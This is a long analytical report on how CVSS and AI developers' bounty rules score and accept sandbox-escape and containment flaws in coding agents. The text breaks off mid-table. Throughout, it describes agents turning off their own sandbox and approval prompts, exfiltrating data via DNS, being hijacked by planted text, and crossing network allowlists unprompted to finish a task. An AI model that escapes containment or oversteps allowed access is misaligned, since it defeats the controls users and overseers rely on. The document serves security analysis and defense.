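Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, has given up on CVSS. *CVSS is dead to us* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a flaw that curl's security team rated low because it required unusual circumstances. The team published no CVSS score, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a score of 9.1 (Critical) to the public record. Stenberg urged CISA to lower it to 5.3 or lower, which he had got from the CVSS calculator. Within 90 minutes, CISA had changed it to 3.4 without explanation.

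The curl team now chooses among four severity levels using its own knowledge of the code. Stenberg doesn't expect CVSS 4.0 to help, because he thinks any single score is too limited for software that people use in so many ways. An AI developer has a similar advantage over an outside scorer, since it knows how its agents behave and what its sandbox is for. But it also pays the bounties and has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to underrate reports. A finder would struggle to challenge a severity level with no published reasoning. With a CVSS vector, the finder can at least see which assumption to dispute.

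FIRST replies to many of these complaints that a base score measures the severity of the flaw itself, and that people shouldn't use it alone to judge risk. Customers are supposed to adjust the score for current threats and their own systems, and then consider factors outside CVSS, such as their exposure. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reported that the Carnegie Mellon researchers thought too many organizations were skipping those steps.

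This is a fair defense of the formula's purpose, but institutions have built rules around the score alone. FIRST's guide notes that a payment-card standard requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher. Stenberg has heard of contracts that require companies to deal with scanner alerts within a set number of days. Under rules like these, whether a developer scores the allowlist hole at 0.0 or 5.5 matters a great deal, however carefully FIRST distinguishes severity from risk.

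### Which metrics struggle with agents?

An agent can repeat an attempt thousands of times with little effort, so it may be able to exploit a flaw that a person would give up on. CVSS already partly accounts for this, because FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker knows the target well, and version 4.0 excludes time and the number of attempts from Attack Complexity.

The problem remains in Attack Requirements, which lowers the score when an attack depends on timing and may need several tries. Attack Complexity can have a similar effect in version 3.1. If the allowlist hole opened only under conditions that the agent couldn't control, the agent's score would fall from 6.5 to 5.6. That reduction makes sense for an intruder who gets a few chances, but it is too large for an agent that can keep trying for hours. This problem doesn't affect the allowlist report because the actual hole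 works every time.

The User Interaction metric is a more serious problem. Version 4.0 classes accepting a prompt or a security warning as Active interaction, the value that lowers the score most. The lower score is based on the assumption that involving a person makes an attack harder. But Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, which suggests that requiring approval often adds very little difficulty. In version 3.1, requiring user action would lower the remote attacker's score from 7.5 to 6.5, and the rating from High to Medium.

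To address this, a team could score the flaw both with and without user interaction and publish its reason for choosing one score over the other. Putting the 93% into the formula would be a mistake, because the weights aren't probabilities and weren't designed to be replaced by measured rates.

The definition is also hard to apply because an agent's role can vary. According to FIRST, the metric covers whether "a separate user (or user-initiated process)" must take part. When an outsider plants text that an agent follows, the attack depends on the agent, which is a process the user started. When the agent acts on its own, it is the attacker, and nobody else needs to take part. The same command from the same agent can therefore count as user interaction in one case and not in the other.

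CVSS has no metric for the chance that a model complies with a malicious instruction. The model's resistance doesn't fit under Attack Complexity, because FIRST reserves that metric for built-in defenses that always stop an attacker who doesn't get around them, and a model's resistance sometimes fails without any special effort from the attacker. It doesn't fit under Attack Requirements either. That metric allows for attacks that succeed only occasionally, but it covers conditions whose main purpose isn't security, and developers train models to resist prompt injection for security.

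It is probably better to leave compliance out of the score. FIRST wants scorers to judge how easy an attack is relative to whatever is vulnerable, which here is the sandbox. Developers install a sandbox for the times when the model misbehaves, so it makes little sense to lower the score of a hole in it because the model usually behaves. The compliance rate still matters for risk, which FIRST distinguishes from severity, and a developer can use it when deciding which of two High flaws to fix first.

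Chains of minor flaws are harder to score. FIRST lets a scorer combine flaws by taking the easiest conditions for exploitation and the worst impact. In its example, one flaw needs a local user but does great damage (7.8), and another can be exploited remotely but does little damage (6.3). Together they score 8.8. For the allowlist report, a team could chain the sandbox flaw with planted text that arrives over the network. That would raise the agent's score from 6.5 to 7.4, which is High.

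This works only if somebody notices the chain. Two finders might report separate weaknesses months apart, and a developer might reasonably rate each one Low and put off the fixes. An agent whose sandbox has both could then combine them before any person does. FIRST suggests that scorers list the kinds of flaw that attackers often chain with the reported one. The list would help a triage team search its old reports, but it doesn't change the individual score.

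Barlow (2026) takes a more favorable view in *Beyond CVSS*, written for Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programs. Barlow distinguishes AI security, which protects a system's data, capabilities and actions, from AI safety, which concerns harmful or unacceptable behavior. If prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot reveal another customer's order, CVSS can score the flaw because it breaches confidentiality. If a model produces hateful language, it may not have leaked or damaged anything, and the harm depends on the audience. The same language would be far worse in marketing for a children's book than on a company's internal page. For such cases, Intigriti offers a severity table that it designs with each customer, so it has a commercial interest in the distinction.

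Barlow is largely right about the allowlist report. Leaked source code is an ordinary loss of confidentiality, which the impact metrics cover. But the chatbot example has an outside attacker and an obvious victim, so it doesn't show how to score an agent that acts alone. Barlow also lists "unsafe tool use" among the safety findings that may not fit CVSS, yet counts an agent's actions as part of security. An agent that misuses its legitimate access could therefore be either a safety or a security finding. CVSS seems able to describe the damage from a containment weakness but not always how the attack happens, which is part of the case for agent-specific schemes such as AIVSS.

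### A sandbox flaw that scored 9.4

In August 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek Harness, open-source software for running coding agents on a user's own computer. Researchers at OX Security, a software security company, found that under the default settings, an agent running inside the software's sandbox could turn off both the sandbox and the approval prompts. The software then logged the change as the user's, because it couldn't distinguish the agent from the user.

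According to OX Security's *CVE-2026-82533*, the researchers reported the flaw on August 24 to VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE identifiers. A fixed version came out on August 27, and OX Security confirmed three days later that the fix worked. The CVE record followed on September 8.

VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness < 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass* rates the flaw 9.4, Critical, under CVSS 4.0. The vector describes a low-complexity attack over the network that needs no privileges or special conditions and only passive user interaction. All six impact ratings are High, three for the product and three for other systems. The score is not reduced for the chance that the model refuses.

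VulnCheck's vector doesn't quite match either of the two attacks that OX Security describes. In the first, the agent follows planted text and escapes from inside the sandbox, even if the user hasn't exposed the product to a network. In the second, the user has exposed it, and a remote attacker takes control directly. The vector rates the attack vector as Network, which fits the second attack, and user interaction as Passive, which fits the first, because the agent meets the planted text during ordinary work. VulnCheck may have combined the two attacks, but it doesn't explain its choices.

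Under the version 3.1 formula, the choice of attacker can change a weakness's severity rating. A weakness that involves a change of scope and high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability scores 9.6 (Critical) if the attacker is remote and needs user action, but 8.8 (High) if the attacker is the agent, treated as a local insider with low privileges.

Scorers have also treated similar flaws differently. In April 2026, VulnCheck scored a sandbox escape in DeerFlow, ByteDance's software for running agents. NVD's *CVE-2026-34430* (2026) shows that VulnCheck left scope unchanged under version 3.1, which gives 8.8. A day later, NIST changed only the scope value, which raises the score to 9.6 and the severity from High to Critical. Under version 4.0, OSV's *CVE-2026-34430* (2026) lists a score of 8.6 with no impact on subsequent systems, whereas VulnCheck marked all three subsequent-system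 impacts High for DeepSeek Harness. The products differ, so each treatment may suit its product, but both flaws let an attacker escape a sandbox.

A third product got a much lower rating, Medium under CVSS 4.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in software that connects agents to the coding tool OpenCode. Untrusted code in the sandbox could use tools outside the sandbox to look up secrets and deploy software without the model's authorization. The record lists several conditions for the attack, including an active session with such tools available, and these may partly explain the lower rating.

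The high score for DeepSeek Harness probably conveyed the right urgency to customers, but the public description is less helpful. OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026) reproduces VulnCheck's text, which says that "attackers" can take control of the agent but never mentions that a sandboxed agent could free itself. A customer who had kept the product off the network might read it and decide that the update could wait, even though the default installation was vulnerable to the agent running inside it.

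## What do developers' published rules accept and reject?

Developers publish their rules as bounty policies or as bug bars, which set out for their engineers how severe each kind of flaw is. A triage team usually checks whether its company's rules cover a reported flaw before scoring the report. If a bounty policy excludes that kind of flaw, the finder may never get a score or a payment, however serious the flaw is.

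OpenAI has two bounty programs. Its Security Bug Bounty opened in April 2023 and had given rewards for 409 flaws by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That month, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as conventional vulnerabilities. Anthropic has one program, with a policy dated May 7, 2026.

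*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which covers its AI products, in October 2025. Microsoft publishes a bug bar for AI systems that sets severity ratings but not rewards. Vercel (2026), a cloud company whose customers run agents' code in its sandboxes, paid for sandbox escapes during a two-week challenge in August.

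| Rules | Accepted | Excluded | Severity ladder | Top reward | Can the agent be the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Conventional flaws, including access beyond a user's permissions | Model safety issues (2023 rules); running code inside the sandbox (2024 rules) | Tiers for each category of target (2023 rules) | $100,000 | OpenAI lists agent risks under the safety program |
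| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no safety or abuse impact | Top reward only for high-severity issues | $7,500 | Yes, if the harm is plausible and material |
| Anthropic bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Insiders, social engineering, model responses, some effects of auto-accept mode | Core and non-core | No maximum in the policy text | No category |
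| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive data or steal a model | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and other content problems | By type of attack and product tier | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | No category |
| Microsoft AI bug bar | Attacks that manipulate a model's responses or extract data through it | Extraction of a system prompt | Critical, Important, Moderate, Low | None, because it sets only severity | No category |
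| Vercel challenge | Escapes from the virtual machine; ways around the network firewall | Escapes from the inner container only | Low ($1,000–5,000), Medium ($5,000–10,000), High ($10,000–25,000), Critical ($25,000–50,000) | $50,000 | Yes, because Vercel assumes that the code is hostile |

Finders usually earn far less than the top rewards. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, reported that OpenAI's security program had paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months, although its maximum was $100,000. The new safety program had rewarded two reports in its first few days, at an average of $500.

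### Where reports of bad behavior go

OpenAI left model safety issues out of its first bounty in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted OpenAI's explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed."

Google has a more practical reason. Kotsovinos and Flynn want people to report content problems through the feedback button in each product because it records details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model. Google also told researchers that a reward program isn't the right format for such problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

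These are good reasons to keep jailbreaks out of a bounty, since a developer could pay for thousands of them and still have a model that sometimes misbehaves. They don't justify excluding containment weaknesses, which are usually discrete bugs that an engineer can fix. By OpenAI's 2023 reasoning, the hole in the allowlist report belongs in an ordinary security bounty, even if the only likely attacker is the model.

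A report may describe both a hole in the sandbox and an agent that misbehaved by using it. A triager who focuses on the agent could send the whole report to a model-safety inbox, where nobody is responsible for the sandbox. OpenAI's safety and security programs should reduce that risk. The safety program accepts issues with meaningful abuse or safety risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", and the two triage teams can reroute reports to each other. But the finder may be paid less if the report is treated as a safety issue, because the maximum reward for safety reports is less than a tenth of the maximum for security reports.

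OpenAI's safety program has three categories for agents. The first covers attacks in which planted text hijacks an agent, if the attack works reliably enough. The second covers agents that perform disallowed actions on OpenAI's website at scale. The third covers any other "potentially harmful action" by an OpenAI agent, if the finder can point to plausible and material harm.

This third category doesn't require an attacker. A researcher could use it to report that Codex had sent a customer's source code to a site the customer never approved, even though no planted text had prompted it to. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the program's rules list Codex among the agents researchers should examine. To earn the top reward, a researcher must report a severe, consistently reproducible issue and recommend a fix.

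However, the category covers only the actions of OpenAI's products. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so an outsider who noticed the attack would have had to read the category broadly to report it through the bounty.

OpenAI's category covers agents' actions rather than the limits placed on them. Someone who finds a weakness in those limits before any agent has used it must explain what harm could follow, and OpenAI decides whether the explanation is plausible.

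### Risks that the user has accepted

Anthropic doesn't classify some dangerous outcomes as vulnerabilities because it considers them the user's choice. For example, in Claude Code's auto-accept-edits mode, the agent can change any file in the current folder without asking, and other software on the computer may later run those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible for this.

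The exclusion is fair up to a point, because the user turned the mode on, the agent had permission to edit the files, and Anthropic doesn't control what other programs do with them. But someone who agrees to automatic edits may not realize that an edit can lead to code running with their full privileges. If the same thing happened while the user believed that a sandbox contained the agent, their consent would be a weaker reason to exclude the report. The exclusion covers only this mode, so it shouldn't be applied to a report like the allowlist one, in which a limit the user had set failed.

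Anthropic also warns finders that it is working on a broader fix for ways around the prompt that asks permission before Claude Code runs a command. It will probably close a new report as a duplicate if that fix would cover the flaw. This saves Anthropic from paying many times for one design problem, but a finder can't see the planned fix and so can't easily tell whether it covers a new flaw.

Under another rule, Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. If a developer with this rule received the allowlist report, it could repair the filter and pay a normal bounty, or it could pay $100 and change the settings page to warn that the list doesn't block everything. The second option is cheaper but leaves every customer with the vulnerability. Sometimes a warning is the correct response, particularly if the feature never did what users assumed,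 but here the developer made a clear promise on the original page.

#### The symlink exclusion

An earlier set of Anthropic's rules may have excluded a kind of flaw that later got a CVE. CVE-2026-39861 is a sandbox escape in Claude Code that involves a symlink, a file system entry that points to another location. After Armor1AI posted the flaw to the forum Hacker News in *Claude Code CVE-2026-39861*, a commenter claimed that they had found it the previous August and that Anthropic's rules put it out of scope at the time. The commenter quoted an exclusion for using "aliased commands, symlinks or other environment-specific settings to bypass permission prompts".

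The evidence for this exclusion is the comment, which quotes a HackerOne page listing the scope of Anthropic's old disclosure program. Anthropic (2026) closed that program on May 7 and moved reports to the bounty program. Neither the exclusions in the body of the old policy nor the text of the bounty policy that replaced it mentions symlinks. Both policies exclude compromises involving an insider.

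If the quotation is accurate, Anthropic excluded some symlink reports and later recognized a symlink escape as a vulnerability. The two decisions may be consistent, because the exclusion concerned permission prompts and the CVE concerned the sandbox. A developer could reasonably decline to defend a permission prompt against unusual file arrangements while promising that its sandbox would withstand them.

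Still, the commenter understood the exclusion to cover the flaw, and other finders could easily have read it the same way. An exclusion that names a technique is risky because the same technique may defeat more than one limit. Anthropic could have avoided the confusion by naming the limit it declined to defend.

#### Google's known issues

Google has never paid for AI flaws that it already knows about, a rule that appeared in its first criteria for AI reports (Google, 2023). The rule became important in November 2025, when Google released Antigravity, a coding tool with a built-in agent. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* described five weaknesses in the product. Some dated back to at least May 2025, when the researcher reported them in Windsurf, a coding tool whose code Google had licensed.

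Google began publishing a list of known issues after researchers started sending in reports. The list included data theft and code execution through planted text (Willison, 2025). Google was working on fixes, but new reports of these problems weren't eligible for a reward.

The usual reason for such a rule is that a company shouldn't pay for information it already has. That works well for a single bug, but "data theft through planted text" is much broader, and a company can know about the general problem without knowing every route by which data can leave. Finders then have little financial reason to look for the remaining routes, although listing the problem at least warns them and customers in advance.

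On the known-issues page, Google also acknowledged that Antigravity's agent was cautious with sensitive files but that nothing enforced this caution, so some of these reports described a missing limit rather than a flaw in an existing one. Google later paid a bounty, CyberScoop reported, for a flaw in Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, where users did have a limit to rely on.

### Rules that need a victim

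Microsoft's bug bar rates prompt injection by what an attacker can do to another user. If planted text lets the attacker steal that user's data or take privileged actions in their name without the user clicking anything, the flaw is Critical. If the user has to click at least once, the flaw is Important, one level lower. Microsoft treats these ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

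This is simpler than CVSS and avoids the argument over whether an attack is local or remote. It also handles hijacked agents sensibly, because it separates injections that only change the model's words from those that steal files. But like CVSS, it assumes that involving the user makes an attack harder, which is doubtful.

Microsoft's published rules have no category for an agent that takes a harmful action on its own, such as crossing a network limit to finish its user's task. Its table of manipulation attacks covers cases where someone feeds the model a hostile input, and its other security table covers information that someone extracts through the model. Microsoft handles harmful content separately. It decides whether the content is in scope based on context, including the depth of the response and whether the information is already available elsewhere, but doesn't give it a severity.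 Microsoft does reserve the right to classify issues that the rules don't cover, so a triager could still accept a report about such an agent.

Google's AI program also requires an attack to have a victim. It accepts attacks that change a victim's account or data, and pays up to $20,000 for reports of them in its flagship products. Reports of sensitive data theft can earn up to $15,000 in flagship products or in the standard tier, which includes Google's coding agent Jules. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* put the overall maximum at $30,000.

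SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope under Google's current rules. That seems to contradict the list of accepted attacks, since prompt injection is an obvious way to change someone's account. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted injections that the victim couldn't see and that changed the victim's account, but excluded jailbreaks that only produced bad content in the finder's own session. So Google probably still means to exclude only injections that have no security effect.

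The exclusion of alignment issues causes more problems for containment reports. When an agent bypasses a limit to finish a task, many people would call that an alignment issue. A triager could therefore use the exclusion to reject a report that also shows a real flaw in the sandbox.

Google's earlier rules also based payment on both the probability and the impact of an attack. A high-impact technique could earn up to $13,337 if an attack was likely but $1,337 if it was unlikely. Under that scheme, a model's resistance to planted text might make an attack less likely and so cut the reward for a sandbox flaw by about 90%. But Google listed probability separately in its reward table, so a finder could see why the amount had fallen.

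The same rules excluded using an AI product for something potentially harmful "that is already possible with other tools". Google's examples were finding flaws in open-source software and answering harmful questions with information already online. Excluding the allowlist report because the user could upload source code with a browser would stretch this rule well beyond its examples.

For the agent built into Chrome, Google's rules are a little broader. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, offered up to $20,000 for breaches of the browser's security boundaries. The Hacker News' *Google adds layered defenses to Chrome* (2025) listed three qualifying results:

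- rogue actions without confirmation
- theft of sensitive data without an effective chance for the user to approve or refuse
- a bypass of a mitigation that should have stopped the attack

The last result helps with containment because the finder can earn a reward by showing that a protective layer failed. The word "effective" also helps, since a prompt that users approve by habit may not give them a real chance to refuse. However, all three results require an attacker to plant text, so the wording would not cover an agent that took a rogue action on its own.

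#### Is the agent an insider?

Anthropic's bounty policy excludes "compromises involving an insider". It doesn't define "insider" or give a reason for the exclusion, but the word presumably refers to employees and contractors, whom finders might otherwise try to bribe or impersonate. An agent is an insider only in the looser sense used to score the allowlist report. If a triager applied that sense to the bounty policy, they would exclude every case in which the agent is the adversary. Anthropic almost certainly doesn't intend this, since it designs much of its own engineering around the possibility that a model may misbehave, but it could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the policy.

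Because the policy excludes social engineering, an outsider who repeated Anthropic's own phishing exercise on one of its employees would break the research guidelines and earn nothing. It makes sense to stop strangers from phishing a company's staff, but a finder reporting a missing network control would have to demonstrate it without deceiving anyone.

### Rules that assume hostile code

Vercel assumes that code in its sandbox is "fully hostile" and trying to reach the host computer or another customer. The code runs in a container, a lightweight form of isolation, inside a small virtual machine. Vercel promises to defend the virtual machine and a firewall outside it, where the sandboxed code can't change the firewall's rules.

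The challenge ran from August 18 to September 1 and offered up to $1 million in total. Vercel set each bounty by the greatest impact the finder could demonstrate and reserved the $50,000 maximum for flaws that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. It also accepted ways of defeating the firewall without leaving the virtual machine, including "reaching destinations the operator did not authorize", which is almost exactly what the allowlist report describes.

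Vercel included the firewall because it believed recent incidents had shown that agents can escape containment through a single overlooked network path. The Stack's *Vercel puts $1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox* linked the challenge to containment failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Vercel's chief technology officer had directed an openly available model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the virtual machine's operating system and built a copy for testing.

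Vercel excluded escapes from the container that stayed inside the virtual machine, on the grounds that the container exists for developers' convenience and isn't a security boundary. A finder may disagree about where the boundary should be, but knows in advance which layer counts. The exclusion also adds little risk for customers as long as the virtual machine remains secure, since Vercel already assumes that an attacker controls everything inside it.

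Vercel's position makes this approach easier. It sells isolation to many customers who share physical machines, so each customer's code runs alongside code from strangers. It also has no model of its own to defend, so assuming that agents are hostile doesn't reflect badly on its product. The challenge lasted only two weeks and partly served to advertise the sandbox. An AI developer with a permanent program would have to handle far more kinds of report, but it could still name its boundaries and assume hostile code inside them, as Vercel did.

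### The allowlist report under each set of rules

To compare the rules, suppose each company sold the coding agent in the allowlist report and received three versions of that report. In the first, the finder shows only that sandboxed code can contact any host. In the second, planted text makes the agent use the flaw to send out a customer's source code. In the third, the agent finds the flaw during ordinary work and uses it to download a missing package from an unapproved site. "Stated" means the published wording covers the case, and "inferred" means the outcome depends on how a triager reads the wording.

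| Rules | The hole alone | Planted text | The agent acts unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, both programs | Uncertain (inferred) | Accepted by the safety program if the attack is reliable (stated) | Category exists (stated); acceptance depends on the harm (inferred) |
| Anthropic | Accepted (inferred) | Accepted (inferred) | Hole accepted, behavior sent to the model-safety address (inferred) |
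| Google AI program | Uncertain without a victim (inferred) | Accepted (stated), unless Google counts it as a known issue (inferred) | Rejected as an alignment issue (inferred) |
| Microsoft AI bug bar | Rated under Microsoft's rules for conventional flaws (inferred) | Critical with no clicks, Important with one or more (stated) | No matching category (inferred) |
| Vercel | Accepted (stated) | Accepted (inferred) | Accepted if the finder can reproduce it live (inferred) |

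OpenAI's answer to the first version is hard to predict. Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (November 2024) quotes older OpenAI security rules that excluded running code inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox, because that was an intended feature, but left room for reports of code running outside it. In the allowlist report, the code stays inside the sandbox and only its network traffic gets out, so neither part of the rule quite applies. In April 2026, OpenAI rejected a report of a Codex sandbox escape as outside the scope of its bounty, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026).

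The finder could submit the report to the safety program instead, but would then need to show plausible and material harm. Stolen source code would probably qualify. A package from an unapproved site is a harder case, because it might have done no damage. A triager who looked only at what happened in that session could reject the report, while one who considered what else the same weakness could let through would probably accept it.

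Anthropic's policy is the easiest of the AI developers' rules to apply to the hole in the network filter alone. It covers flaws in code, and none of its exclusions clearly fits a broken filter. The unprompted version is more complicated because the agent's decision to use an unknown site is a matter of model behavior. A sensible triager would keep the report in the bounty program to address the filter flaw and send a copy to the model-safety team, but the policy doesn't provide for splitting a report.

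Among the rules for AI products, only OpenAI's safety program has an explicit category for an agent that acts unprompted. Vercel doesn't need one, because it judges reports by whether code crossed the boundary, regardless of why. Anthropic can reach a good result by ignoring the agent and treating the weakness as an ordinary bug. Google and Microsoft could do the same under their rules for conventional software, but a finder would have trouble fitting the report into their AI rules.

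A finder who wants to be paid therefore has a good reason to add an outside attacker to the story. If the attacker plants text for the agent to read, the report has a victim and a recognized category, and under Microsoft's bug bar it also has a severity. The finder may add the attacker even when the agent is more likely to use the hole during ordinary work. The developer then receives another report about prompt injection, and may train the model to resist the planted text but put off fixing the filter.

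## When is a finding only defense in depth?

A developer that doesn't want to fix a hole in a sandbox can call the sandbox defense in depth, meaning an extra layer it never promised would hold. The label is sometimes accurate, but it can leave a serious flaw without a fix or a CVE even after the developer has reproduced it, so it matters who applies the label and on what grounds. Since 2018, Microsoft has published its own version of the distinction between promised protections and defense in depth for Windows.

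### How Microsoft draws the line

When someone reports a flaw in Windows, Microsoft asks whether it violates "the goal or intent" of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to fix. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to release a security update or guidance. Otherwise, by default, it only considers fixing the flaw in the next version of Windows.

Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust, and it names ten in Windows. One keeps ordinary programs out of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another stops users from reading each other's files, and a third is AppContainer, a sandbox for Windows apps. Microsoft doesn't treat anything else as a boundary by default. It also lists a few components that people often mistake for boundaries, such as Windows Server Containers, and tells customers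 who need to isolate hostile tenants to use a stronger kind of container.

Microsoft lists defense-in-depth features separately. They make attacks harder but may have limitations by design. One of them shuffles the layout of a program's memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. Microsoft argues that bypassing such a feature poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker still needs a flaw in a security boundary or another technique, such as tricking the user. So it doesn't fix these bypasses by default, though it may address them in a later version.

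A company can pay for a finding it labels defense in depth without promising to fix it. Microsoft says its bounty programs cover many defense-in-depth features, but it pays nothing for bypasses of one of them, User Account Control, the Windows prompt that requests approval before a program makes system-wide changes.

Two features can do much the same job and still be on different lists. AppLocker and Windows Defender Application Control both restrict which programs can run on Windows, but Microsoft intends to fix bypasses only of Windows Defender Application Control. The difference is in what Microsoft has promised, which customers can look up before choosing between the two.

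#### Flaws that combine with intended behavior

Microsoft's separate severity ratings for Windows include a rule that is useful for agents. If a flaw can combine with by-design behavior to produce a more serious class of flaw, Microsoft rates it at the more serious class. For example, a flaw that normally only raises an attacker's privileges would be rated as remote code execution if a feature working as intended let the attacker use the flaw to run code remotely.

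Many of the behaviors that make an agent dangerous are intended. It reads text from strangers and runs code it wrote itself, often without asking for approval. Combined with these behaviors, a hole in the network filter lets a stranger use text the agent reads to make it send out a customer's source code. A team that examines only the filter may consider the hole minor.

The rule also weakens the usual reason for calling a finding defense in depth, which is that the attacker still needs a second flaw. With an agent, the attacker may need only the product's ordinary features. Microsoft wrote the rule for Windows, so another developer would have to choose to adopt it.

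### "Complete isolation" at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents. Its Code Interpreter runs agents' code in small virtual machines, and customers choose how much network access the code gets. AWS originally advertised one of the options, Sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access".

BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reported that code in this mode could still use DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and that an attacker could use those lookups to communicate with the code and take data out. BeyondTrust, a security company, gives this history:

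| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the flaw, with an initial CVSS score of 8.1 |
| September 4 | AWS reproduced the first report |
| October 22 | AWS reproduced a fuller demonstration, which it had asked for, and acknowledged the impact |
| November 1 | AWS deployed a fix |
| November 17 | AWS said it had rolled back the fix "due to other factors" and was working on a better one |
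| December 23 | AWS decided to change the documentation instead of fixing the flaw |
| December 30 | AWS gave the flaw a score of 7.5 and the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop |
| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust published its findings |
| April 15 | AWS closed the path |

AWS said in a public statement that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode needed DNS to reach Amazon S3, the company's storage service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* also reported that AWS considered the behavior intended.

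Both scores are in the High range, so AWS gave a High score to something it said was not a defect. The score and the label can be consistent, because a score can measure possible damage while the label depends on what the developer promised. But AWS had promised complete isolation when BeyondTrust reported the flaw. It weakened the promise afterward, and its *Resource management* page now describes Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access to AWS services".

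Customers had made decisions based on the original wording. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, independently reported the same flaw on November 17. It found that customers often gave sandboxed code highly privileged roles that they would never have given to code with public network access. According to BeyondTrust, the default role in AWS's own starter toolkit could read every storage bucket and stored secret in the customer's account. Changing the documentation does not protect these customers until they read it and reduce the permissions.

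AWS advised customers who needed complete isolation to use VPC mode instead, which connects the code to a private network that the customer controls. Gebala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested the modes on April 26. Sandbox mode no longer looked up outside domain names, but VPC mode still did unless the customer added a DNS firewall. Gebala didn't try to take any data out, so the test showed an open path but not a complete leak. AWS had mentioned that VPC mode gave customers control over DNS, but a customer who only switched modes could have ended up with the same gap.

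The test also casts some doubt on AWS's reason for leaving DNS open. Sandbox mode could still reach S3 after AWS blocked outside lookups, so the storage feature didn't need them. AWS may have needed more time to build a fix that didn't break anything, but in that case "fix delayed" would have been more accurate than "intended behavior".

OpenAI made a different decision about a very similar flaw. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that the environment where ChatGPT runs code, which OpenAI meant to keep off the internet, also leaked data through DNS. OpenAI said it had already identified the problem internally, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

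### A valid flaw in the wrong place

OpenAI was less willing to fix a Codex flaw disclosed as ZDI-26-305. If a user had Codex process a malicious repository, the attacker's code could escape the sandbox and run with that user's privileges. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a program that reports flaws to software makers, reported it to OpenAI on February 24, 2026, and OpenAI said on April 6 that it had reproduced the behavior.

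A week later, OpenAI rejected the report as outside the scope of its bounty. ZDI replied that it doesn't accept bounties and asked when the fix would arrive. OpenAI answered the same day that the flaw was not in the default Codex product. On April 17, ZDI told OpenAI that it would publish the flaw as a zero-day, meaning one without a fix, and did so on April 28.

ZDI was right to separate the two questions. The scope of a bounty determines whether a finder gets paid, not whether users need a fix. OpenAI's second answer was more relevant, because a flaw outside the default product probably affects fewer people. But people who use the affected part may have just as much reason to expect the sandbox to work. ZDI's advisory doesn't identify that part and only summarizes OpenAI's reasons, so an outsider can't tell how many users were at risk.

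Google accepted two reports about its coding tool Antigravity but disputed their severity. Both described ways an agent could get code to run outside the sandbox, one of which defeated Secure Mode, the tool's strictest setting. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that Google praised both reports for their "exceptional quality" and put them in the category "Other valid security vulnerabilities", but downgraded them as difficult to exploit. For the first, Google explained that the attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing planted text.

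This is a better way to handle a disagreement, because a developer that accepts a report as valid but reduces its severity still acknowledges the flaw. Google's reason for the downgrade is less convincing, because programmers open unfamiliar repositories all the time and planted text is one of the main things an agent's sandbox is supposed to contain.

### One flaw, three answers

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel work at Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI agents. Another of their findings is useful because three developers judged almost the same flaw. It involved Docker, a widely used program for running applications in containers. Docker's background service runs outside the agent's sandbox and has broad access to the computer, so an agent that can give it instructions may reach files the sandbox is meant to protect.

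*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) demonstrated this on Macs with Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent could read and change files throughout the user's home directory.

| Product | Developer's judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A flaw of High severity | Fix and public advisory |
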